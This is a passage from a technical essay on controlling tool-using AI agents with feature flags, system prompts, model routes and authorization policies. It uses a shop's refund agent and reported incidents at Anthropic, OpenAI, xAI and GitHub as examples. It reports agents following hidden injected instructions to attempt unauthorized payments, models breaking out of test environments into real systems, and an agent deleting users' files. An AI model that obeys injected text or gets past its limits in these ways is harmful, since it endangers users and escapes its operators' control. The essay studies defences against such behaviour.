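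The same problem can spread between sessions. One sub-agent might read web pages and write a summary, which another sub-agent with access to records and email reads. Each has at most two properties according to its flags, but a hostile instruction could pass from the pages into the summary. An agent that saves notes, as the JP Morgan coding agent can, might carry the instruction into next week's work. The shop should give summaries and notes the same label as the material they came from, and have the harness check that label before it offers the second agent any tools.

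## What happens when the changed setting is a system prompt or a model route?

Two support agents with the same flags can behave very differently if they have different system prompts or run on different models. An operator can change either one while the agent is running. The harness sends the system prompt to the model on every turn, so a sentence added to the prompt can affect the next reply. The model router decides which model, or which setting of it, answers each request, and it may decide based on a single number, such as the share of requests that go to a cheaper model.

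The refund flag controls one tool, but a sentence in the prompt can affect everything the agent does. Suppose an employee adds "Keep replies short" because customers have complained about long emails. That sentence is also in the model's input when it decides whether to ask for a photo of the broken lamp and when it writes up a case for the staff queue.

A schema can reject "100 euros" in a numeric field, but it cannot reject a badly chosen sentence in a system prompt, because any text is a valid prompt. Routes are easier to check because a model's name can be compared with a list of valid names. *Incident with Copilot Availability* (GitHub, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026, GitHub's systems treated a configuration change for its coding assistant, Copilot, as invalid, and most of the leading chat models disappeared from the product. In December 2025, a feature flag made Copilot's main code-completion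 model appear unavailable, and up to 65 percent of completion requests failed before engineers turned the flag off (GitHub, 2025). Both faults lasted about 70 minutes and caused obvious errors, but no error appears when a router picks a working model of the wrong kind.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

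In the first case, Anthropic deliberately changed a default. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's reasoning effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks, with slightly worse results, so on 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the change in the program. It also added several reminders that users could switch back, but most kept medium. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

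The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. After an idle hour, the conversation is no longer in the prompt cache, so resuming it uses more of the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token conversation would use a significant part of their allowance on the next message. On 26 March, Anthropic therefore began to clear old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session.

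Claude Code was supposed to clear its older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it kept doing so on every later turn, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it lost even the reasoning behind the current step. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it was doing so. The repeated clearing also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

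The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own daily use. It occurred only in stale sessions, which are unusual in tests but common in real work. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

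Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the third change added a sentence to the system prompt limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the sentence with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed (ablation). One evaluation showed that the length limit had lowered performance by 3 percent, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

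When a company runs many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, but the same drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The earlier tests could easily have missed an effect of this size. Suppose a model completes 60 percent of an evaluation's tasks under the old prompt and 57 percent under the new one. On a 200-task evaluation, the worse prompt will do at least as well as the better one more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold, Anthropic would need about 4,200 runs with each prompt, or fewer if it compared results task by task.

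### Why the causes were hard to separate

The three changes started and ended on different days:

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | History-clearing bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | Fixed in the new version | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | Fixed in the new version | Yes |

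They also affected different people. The lower default didn't affect users who had set the effort to high, and the bug didn't affect those who never left a session idle, so two users could try the same task on the same day and disagree about whether anything was wrong. When Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April, users with stale sessions still had problems, which could have made it seem that the default wasn't a cause. The length limit arrived on the same day as a new model, so a user who noticed worse code might reasonably have blamed the model.

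Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Many employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the problems harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions.

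OpenAI had faced a similar problem six months earlier, when users reported that its coding agent was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated and found several small causes but no single large one. They included slightly weaker results on some older hardware and a bug that, in under 0.25 percent of sessions, made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. The engineers had used feature flags to introduce infrastructure changes safely, but each flag was another possible cause to rule out, so they removed over 60 and prepared to remove 80 more.

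Percentage rollouts could have made it easier for Anthropic to separate the causes of the complaints. If the company had given the lower effort and the history clearing to independently chosen halves of its users, a quarter would have had neither change, a quarter both, a quarter only the lower effort and a quarter only the history clearing. Comparing complaints across the four groups would have shown which change was responsible. Engineers would still have had to look at resumed sessions separately, because the history-clearing bug affected only those.

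Anthropic now evaluates every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. If a change might make the agent less capable, Anthropic gives it a trial period, tests it more broadly and releases it gradually. It also plans to have more employees use the exact public build. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on the faulty change as well. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not, so Anthropic is giving the reviewer access to more code.

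The plan covers each known weakness, but Anthropic's account includes no results showing how well it works. Some users disputed the motives behind the changes. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save money and cited delays as an excuse.

### Grok's borrowed instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three failures in 2025 involving the prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. In February, Grok briefly avoided sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports the explanation of xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone.

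In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to direct a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its prompts on GitHub, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

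Review and publication did not stop Grok from praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler" in July. According to xAI's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code elsewhere in the system brought discarded instructions back into use on the night of 7 July, much as Knight Capital's reused flag had revived Power Peg. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then removed lines one at a time to find the cause. One line told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. A reviewer might easily have approved the last two, but on a thread full of extremist posts they led Grok to write similar ones.

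If the text came back through a code update, a rule about reviewing prompt edits may never have applied. Publication failed because xAI was updating its collection of published prompts by hand. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, could not find the line about political correctness anywhere in the collection's history. He suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

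xAI also used prompts to repair its models. Willison (2025) describes a line added to Grok 4's prompt a week later, which told the model to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A company can put such a line in place within hours, whereas retraining a model takes much longer.

OpenAI did the same in 2026 to stop a model from bringing up goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models had been mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more often since GPT-5.1, but no failing evaluation had pointed to a particular change. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 by the time it found the cause. OpenAI therefore added a line to that model's prompt in Codex forbidding talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly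 relevant. Like a flag, such a line can outlast its purpose. If a later model doesn't have the habit, the line only takes up space or makes the agent reluctant to discuss a user's app for tracking pigeons.

### Requests sent to a different model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router called the "autoswitcher" determined which requests needed slower, more careful reasoning. It failed for part of the first day. ChatGPT kept answering, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He also promised to adjust how the switcher made its decisions and to show users more clearly which model was answering.

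In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on a $5 subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that these users then got by default GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. The change gave hundreds of millions of people a different default model.

Anthropic had a longer routing failure that same August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says a bug affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August and grew worse from 29 August until Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. The router was sending the affected requests to servers meant for very long conversations. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two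 other bugs, one in server settings and one in a compiler, corrupted output at about the same time. Each bug caused different symptoms on different hardware.

Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, says the routing was "sticky", so a session sent to the wrong servers tended to stay there. Without stickiness, at the misrouting rate of the worst hour, a session of 20 requests would have had about a 97 percent chance of at least one bad route, but most of its answers would have been normal. With sticky routing, most sessions avoided the wrong servers, and the rest got consistently worse service. An average across all users would therefore have understated how bad the service was for the people affected.

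Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect. Willison's post *Anthropic* quotes both explanations from the company's post-mortem. Recovering from mistakes makes an agent more useful, but it also makes faults harder to detect from its final answers. The shop might learn more by counting how often its agent has to repeat a lookup or correct a refund amount before finishing a case.

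Providers also reroute requests on purpose. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software checks for suspected hacking and sends flagged requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. Legitimate programming can also trigger this, and repeated flags can move a whole account to the older model. In a February 2026 forum post titled *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user shared a log entry listing GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 5 covers cases where a user chose a Fable 5 model but a safeguard redirected their question.

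An agent with several parts can end up running on more than one model. According to Anthropic's guide, as quoted by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), only the sub-agent whose request was refused moves to Opus, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. InfoQ reports complaints from Claude Code users on Reddit that the tool hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expect and shows this only in its detailed logs. One user pointed out that a person working interactively can notice and correct a weak answer, but in an automated process the damage may not appear until several tasks later.

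### The same permission in a different agent

None of these changes gave an agent a new tool, but some affected how it used the tools it had. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls from the period of the complaints. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before changing it to editing sooner, with less reasoning. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in her audit, but the pattern fits the causes Anthropic found. A dashboard of capability flags would not have shown the shift, because Claude Code could read and edit files the whole time.

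A new model's behavior can also make an existing permission more dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that the model sometimes tried to set up a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the setting that tells programs where a user's own files are, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or automatic review. Full access had always allowed such a deletion, but how often it happens depends on whether the model tends to redefine `$HOME`. A user who had worked safely in that mode with an earlier model therefore had no evidence about GPT-5.6. The reports were too few to show that GPT-5.6 was worse overall.

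A prompt can also reduce a risk. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports some regressions in how the models respond to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the prompt on claude.ai largely dealt with them. Because the improvement depends on that prompt, a company that uses the same model with its own prompt does not automatically get it.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and refunds 500 of them, at an average of 40 euros. An employee adds a sentence to the system prompt asking the agent to settle complaints in one reply where possible. Paying is often the quickest way to settle a complaint, so refunds rise to 650 a day. The shop now spends an extra 6,000 euros a day, although nobody has changed the refund flag, the refund ceiling or the list of eligible accounts. Lowering the reasoning effort could have a similar effect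 if the agent stopped checking the customer's story against the order.

A new prompt can make old test results unreliable, just as a new model can. After each edit, the shop has to decide how much of the evidence from its refund trial still applies. Nearly all of it probably does after a spelling correction, but the sentence about settling complaints in one reply calls for a new trial. Results from testing the tool gateway stay valid longer, because a gateway that blocks refunds above 50 euros will block them whatever the model or prompt.

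### Versioned bundles

The shop can reduce the problem by releasing the prompt, model and tools together. A versioned bundle is a numbered, unchangeable record of everything that shapes the agent's behaviour:

```
bundle:             support-agent-58
model:              model A, high effort
system prompt:      version 31
tools:              records, drafts, email, refunds
tested fallback:    model B, with records and drafts only
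```

LaunchDarkly's complete configurations for agents, described earlier, work in much the same way. The flag platform assigns each account a bundle, and an operator who sees trouble moves the accounts back to bundle 57. Restoring only the old prompt could pair it with a new model it wasn't meant for. Bundles also leave fewer combinations to test. Four prompts, three models, two effort levels and the 32 states of the five flags make 768 combinations, but the shop might need to test only two or three bundles.

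The kill switches should stay outside the bundle so that they still act at once. The harness can offer the model only those tools that are both in the bundle and currently enabled:

tools offered = tools in the bundle ∩ tools enabled now

As with Kim and Kang's snapshots, an operator can then remove a tool but cannot add one that the shop has not tested with the bundle.

If bundle 58 has a new prompt and a new model, and refunds go up, the shop won't know which change caused the increase. Anthropic had this problem when it released its length limit with Opus 4.7. The shop should change one part at a time where it can, or test an intermediate bundle with the new model and the old prompt.

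Conversations in progress also need a rule. Keeping each one on the bundle it started with avoids confusing the model mid-task. But people return to sessions after days, so a faulty bundle could stay in use long after the shop had replaced it. The harness should give each bundle an expiry date and move any conversation resumed after that date to a current bundle.

**Gating by model.** Anthropic wrote its length limit to restrain Opus 4.7, but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It now instructs developers to restrict a change made for one model to that model. Models can differ a great deal in the prompts that suit them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that the company made the cut for the Fable 5 models, which do better with fewer instructions and can be held back by examples.

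Gating also has to cover requests that a provider reroutes. The reply normally names the model that wrote it, so the harness can check that name against the bundle before it runs any tool call. If model B calls the refund tool but the shop has tested refunds only with model A, the harness can send the case to the staff queue. Hyrax warns that the name in the reply is not enough with Claude's fallback, and that only a more detailed usage record reliably shows which model handled each turn. A sudden shortage of models can cause the same problem. In August 2026, Copilot offered as few as one model for about an hour after its systems failed to read a new list, according to GitHub (2026). A harness that used whatever model was available might have given the refund tool to one the shop had not tested with it.

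The shop should evaluate every edit by running the new bundle on past complaints, with the refund tool connected to a test copy of the payment system, and comparing the results with the old bundle's. It should count refunds and the euros refunded as well as good answers. Testing about 170 complaints with each bundle gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a change as large as the one above, from 50 to 65 percent of complaints. Some of the test conversations should be long, and some should resume after a pause, because Anthropic's bug appeared only in such conversations. The shop should also keep its old prompts so that it can evaluate them again later, as the Codex team did to rule out two months of prompt changes.

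A published prompt lets outsiders connect a change in behaviour to a change in the text. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not publish the prompts of their leading systems, while xAI had started doing so after its May incident. Anthropic publishes the prompts of its consumer apps with their history. Willison (2026) converted that history into a format that lets anyone compare two versions line by line, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

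OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, with the code, which is how outsiders found the line about goblins. Willison noted that Anthropic's collection did not include Claude Code's prompt as of September 2026. After Anthropic announced that it had removed the length limit, a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt. An official history would have made it easy to check whether these were the same lines. One commenter asked Anthropic to at least tell users when the prompt has changed. A company that builds on someone else's agent needs that notice to know when to rerun its tests.

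## Can a feature flag serve as a security boundary?

In code, a feature flag and a permission check look almost the same:

```
if flag_is_on("issue_refunds", account):
    offer_refund_tool()

if is_authorized(agent, "issue_refund", order, amount):
    pay_refund()
```

The blog post *Feature flags and authorization abstract the same concept* (2023) argues that feature flags and authorization may differ only in how programmers use them and in what happens when someone gets past them. A faulty flag usually shows somebody the wrong promotion, while a faulty permission check can expose other people's data. The difference in consequences shrinks when a flag controls an agent's tools, because a faulty flag on a refund tool can let the agent pay out money.

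Authorization is also different from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can pass authentication and still fail authorization. The payment system may have verified that a request came from the shop's agent, but it also needs to check whether the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

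Individual products vary, but the usual differences are these:

| | Feature flag | Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which behaviour is active for this customer now? | May this identity perform this action on this resource? |
| Where the check runs | Often inside the program it controls, sometimes on the user's device | At a point that every request has to pass |
| If the check fails | The program uses a fallback value, which may be "on" | The system refuses |
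| Who changes it | Product managers, developers and operators | Usually a security or platform team |
| What the log contains | Mainly changes to the flag | Each decision, with the identity and the reason |
| If someone tries to get round it | It may not hold | It is supposed to hold |

### One tool, many possible calls

When the refund flag is on, the agent can request a refund of 40 euros to the customer's card or 4,000 euros to a stranger's account. The flag has the same value in both cases. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this kind of control capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call may go ahead, given its amount and destination.

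Mellafe Zuvic examined three widely used kits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools the agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. In a test, LangChain ran a call he supplied that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. His own control, ScopeGate, blocked the call because the account was not on the operator's list.

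He wrote that call in advance, so the test shows how LangChain handles a bad call but not how often a model makes one. For the frequency, he cites a companion study of 27 models, which presented hidden instructions as a necessary step in the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action about 60 percent of the time on average, and the flagship models about 19 percent.

Permission checks can have bugs. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. A call with the special value "not a number" as its amount got through, because that value is not greater than anything. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a number between zero and the ceiling, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong during the check.

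The two kinds of log also record different things. A flag's history can show who turned on refunds and when, but the shop needs a record of the agent's decision to find out why it paid a particular refund. Suresh and Gao (2026) warn in *AgentCap* that a program that logs its decisions in a separate step can omit one or record it wrongly. Their system creates the decision and its record in the same step.

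### Who may change a flag

According to FeatBit, platform or security teams often control credentials and network access, while product, engineering or operations teams control releases. This division is part of why flags are convenient, but it also makes a flag a weak barrier on its own. If 40 employees can edit the refund flag and no other control stops the agent from issuing refunds, any of them, or anyone who steals one of their logins, can let it do so.

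Unleash, which also sells a flag platform, warns that one wrong toggle can do as much damage as a malicious code deployment. It suggests that a developer might edit flags in test environments but only read them in production. Datadog's *Permissions and Access Control for Feature Flags* describes such controls for each environment. The shop should use them and give the agent's own identity no write access.

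### A flag that the agent can reach

Unleash's advice for browsers and phones is "Never trust the client". A flag on a customer's phone can hide the refund button, but the customer controls the phone, so the shop's server has to check every refund request itself.

An agent can be in the same position as that customer. It can change the flag if it can edit the file that contains it or has a login to the flag platform, and it can bypass the flag if it can rewrite the code that reads the value. Such a flag restrains only an agent that leaves it alone, and even an agent that isn't hostile may not. A coding agent asked to repair a failing refund test might find that refunds are off and turn them on, as it would fix any other wrong setting.

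Agents have got past limits in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. In Anthropic's own incidents, the limit existed only in the prompt, which described the Claude models' environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. By September Anthropic had found four such incidents. It concluded that the models had behaved recklessly, but that the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

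To stop the agent from bypassing a flag, the shop has to store the flag where the agent cannot write and check it at the tool gateway. Mellafe Zuvic extends this to indirect influence. If a model helps to write the list of approved accounts, someone who manipulates the model can get an account onto the list, and the gateway will then approve payments to it.

### The layered rule

The shop can use both kinds of check by requiring a refund to pass three conditions:

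```
proceed = is_authorized(agent, "issue_refund", order, amount)
          and flag_is_on("issue_refunds", account)
          and (approval_given or not approval_required)
```

Let A be the set of calls that the authorization policy allows, F the set that the flags leave on, and H the set that either have a person's approval or don't need it. Then:

calls that proceed = A ∩ F ∩ H ⊆ A

Whatever value the flag has, no call outside A can go ahead. The flag can only narrow what authorization allows.

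An authorization policy that allows refunds whenever the flag is on would break this rule, because the flag then grants the permission. So would letting a flag such as `require_refund_approval` waive approval, which makes H larger. The authorization policy should therefore set minimum approval requirements, such as approval for every refund above 50 euros, and flags should only be able to add to them.

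In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea at the data company Redpanda. The owner of a data source writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy, written for one agent, can lower this maximum but, as they prove, never raise it. A person can approve a call that the system is holding but cannot override the owner's refusal. If the system cannot identify the agent or load the policy, it refuses the call. The proof assumes that every call passes through the checkpoint and that the system correctly interprets what each call does. It does not show that the owner set the right maximum.

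### Refunds when something goes wrong

Suppose the shop's authorization policy lets the agent refund only the current customer's order, to the original payment card, up to 100 euros. Refunds above 50 euros need a person's approval.

**A stale flag.** Under the layered rule, the manager in the courier-strike example could not have used a flag alone to allow 400-euro refunds without approval. Someone responsible for payments would first have had to raise the limit and waive approval in the authorization policy, preferably with an end date two weeks away. After that date the old limits would return, and the forgotten flag could not override them. If nobody set an end date, the looser policy would stay in force, and the layered rule would not help.

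An employee might mean to turn on refunds for 1 percent of accounts but type 100. Authorization would still block payments to strangers and refunds above 100 euros, but not a bad decision to refund 40 euros. With 500 refunds a day at an average of 40 euros, the agent would pay out 20,000 euros a day on its own judgement, instead of the roughly 200 the shop had planned to risk.

A limit on the total would contain this mistake, but such limits seem to be a weak point of current systems. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main gaps. Millstone and colleagues designed such a limit but did not include a working version in their released software.

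**Stolen credentials.** The damage depends on what the thief has:

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the flag platform | Turn on refunds for every account | Authorization and approval |
| The agent's credential for the tool gateway | Request refunds as the agent | All three checks, including the flag if an operator turns it off |
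| Password for the payment system | Pay refunds without using the gateway | Only the payment system's own limits |
| Login to the authorization policy | Raise the limits and waive approval | The flag, if the thief cannot change it too |

If the thief has the payment password, the shop has to cancel it. The shop can reduce the risk of theft by never giving the agent the password. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the credential for the final system stays behind the checkpoint.

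Suresh and Gao's AgentCap also limits what an attacker can do with a stolen permission. It issues a signed permission for each approved action, tied to one agent and one session. In their example policy for a bank, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. In their tests, every attempt to reuse a permission in another session failed, but they assumed that nobody could steal the signing keys.

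### Two controls or one?

FeatBit says that agents need both permissions and flags. It sells a flag platform, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its argument is reasonable. A permission can allow an agent to call the ticket system, but it is a clumsy way to limit automatic drafts to employees this week or to send a new prompt to 5 percent of traffic. FeatBit lists using flags as security controls as a common mistake, and says that if an agent should never reach a system, the operator should fix the agent's credentials or network access.

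Not every flag vendor has kept flags separate from authorization. ConfigCat (2024) advertised flags as a way to change users' access rights in real time. NHI Mgmt Group (2026) summarises a webinar in which Flagsmith, which sells flags, and Cerbos, which sells authorization software, recommended keeping the two apart. Both companies benefit if customers buy two products, but mixing them is still dangerous. NHI Mgmt Group warns that many security teams discover only after an outage, a bypass or an audit problem that a release flag now controls who can do what.

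AWS takes a different approach in AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS recommends turning capabilities on and off by changing the access policies themselves, and suggests a separate configuration service only for finer switches within the agent's logic. AWS sells the policy service too. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once a company attaches policies to its gateway, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits. In simplified Cedar, the shop's refund policy might be:

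```
permit (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

To turn refunds off, an operator adds one line:

```
forbid (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource);
```

In Cedar, a single "forbid" overrides any number of "permits", so this line works as a kill switch. It also changes the list of tools the agent receives, because the gateway omits any that the policies would always refuse.

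Cedar can also base a rule on facts the model cannot alter. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's tier comes from a signed identity token, while the order quantity comes from the model's tool call. The shop could probably run a percentage rollout by putting each account's bucket number in the token and permitting refunds only for buckets below 100.

### When policies change as fast as flags

FeatBit's claim that permissions are too static for day-to-day releases is less true than it was. A book chapter from Manning describes authorization systems that evaluate rules about the current context at run time. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* says that policy changes in AgentCore take effect within a few seconds, about as quickly as a flag change. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can edit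 the policies without changing the agent's code.

Some companies have merged the two controls completely. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway where one file determines both which tools a caller can see and which it can use. Administrators edit the file under version control, and the gateway applies it again when the call arrives. Using one file for both removes the risk that a flag and a permission will conflict.

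So speed no longer distinguishes flags from authorization very well. The remaining differences are default behavior, resistance to attackers, and who may widen access. Merging the two controls makes it harder to control who may widen access. An employee on the night shift should be able to stop refunds, but if the kill switch is a line in the access policy, the same employee may also be able to raise the refund limit.

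AWS's Cedar Analysis can help with this problem by proving whether a new set of policies permits more than the old one. In AWS's example, a policy allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. Somebody then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new policy is longer and looks stricter, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old one refused. Cedar Analysis reports the change as more permissive. The shop could use this analysis to enforce its existing rule that any employee on duty may reduce the agent's powers, but adding to them requires review.

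Fast policies also bring back some of the dangers of flags. Each AgentCore policy can be active or in a log-only mode, where the gateway records what the policy would have done but doesn't enforce it, which is useful for trying out a new rule on live traffic. But switching a "permit" to log-only takes away a permission, while switching a "forbid" to log-only removes a prohibition. A second switch puts all of a gateway's policies into log-only mode, so that none of them blocks anything. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a test of this mode in which a $2,000 refund went through even though the policy should have refused it. If a shop forgot to switch enforcement back on after a trial, its refund limit would still appear in the policy but would not restrict the agent.

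The policy itself may also be wrong. AgentCore can translate ordinary English into Cedar, but *AutoCedar* (2026) suggests that this is hard to do correctly. A language model working alone wrote a policy equivalent to the correct one in 132 of 200 cases. When a program checked each attempt against a reviewer-approved plan, the figure rose to 178. In the completed runs, every remaining error came from the plan. Automatic analysis can find a rule that contradicts itself, but it can't detect a mistaken request, such as a manager asking for 100 euros when they meant 10.

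### Permissions written for each task

A fixed refund policy has to cover every conversation the agent might have. Several research systems try to generate a narrower policy for each task. In Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. For a complaint about a broken lamp, the initial rules might let the agent only look up that customer's orders.

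The agent may need more power once it has found the order, so the model can propose new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new ones allow, Progent applies the change automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver makes this comparison by checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. A hostile web page might cause the model to propose a rule that lets the agent email a stranger, but the solver would identify the rule as an expansion of what the agent is allowed to do. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6 percent of proposed changes needed approval.

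They ran Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o, which is now an old model:

| Protection | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9 percent |
| Progent's first rules, never updated | 2.5 percent |
| Progent, approving every expansion automatically | 1.0 percent |
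| Progent, with a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 0 percent |

On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Shi and colleagues also tested a simpler defence in which a model chose the tools for each task and removed the others, much as a capability flag would. It blocked fewer attacks than Progent and prevented more legitimate work. Removing a tool can make the user's task impossible, but leaving it in place allows every use of it, including the attacker's. This is some of the more direct evidence that tool-level switches are too coarse for security, although the researchers were comparing their own system with a rival.

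Progent's rules are only as good as the model or person who writes them, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. The paper adds that hostile text in a tool's result could lead the model that updates the rules to relax them. The solver can catch such a change, but someone still has to reject it. If a tired employee approves everything, the shop would get roughly the result in the third row of the table.

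Suresh and Gao ran Progent's published software on a newer version of AgentDojo and found a larger drop in completed tasks. Under attack, the agent completed 59.64 percent of its users' tasks with Progent and 74.88 percent with AgentCap. Progent's rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls. AgentCap instead checks whether a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, came from a trusted source. But Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's rules themselves after reading descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, which probably helped. In a single run with the newer GPT-5.4, AgentCap reduced the attack success rate from 33.23 percent to zero.

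Millstone and colleagues found a similar trade-off. In tests on simulated business software, agents saw protected data, revealed it or took a forbidden action in 57.6 percent of trials when only a prompt restrained them, and in 0.2 percent with the checkpoint. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the checkpoint, 60.9 percent instead of 79.1. But the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points, which means that much of the work the checkpoint prevented had been unsafe. If the shop's agent lost a similar share of its cases, those cases would go to the staff queue.

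None of these systems controls what the agent writes in its final answer. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, four answers contained a protected value that the agent had never received but had worked out from other information. At the shop, a hostile web page could still lead the agent to promise a customer 400 euros in the chat. The gateway would refuse the payment, but the customer would already have read the promise.

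## Are per-tool flags a sound way to widen what an agent may do?

Per-tool flags work well for introducing and withdrawing an agent's powers, but they define those powers poorly and provide no evidence that the agent should have them.

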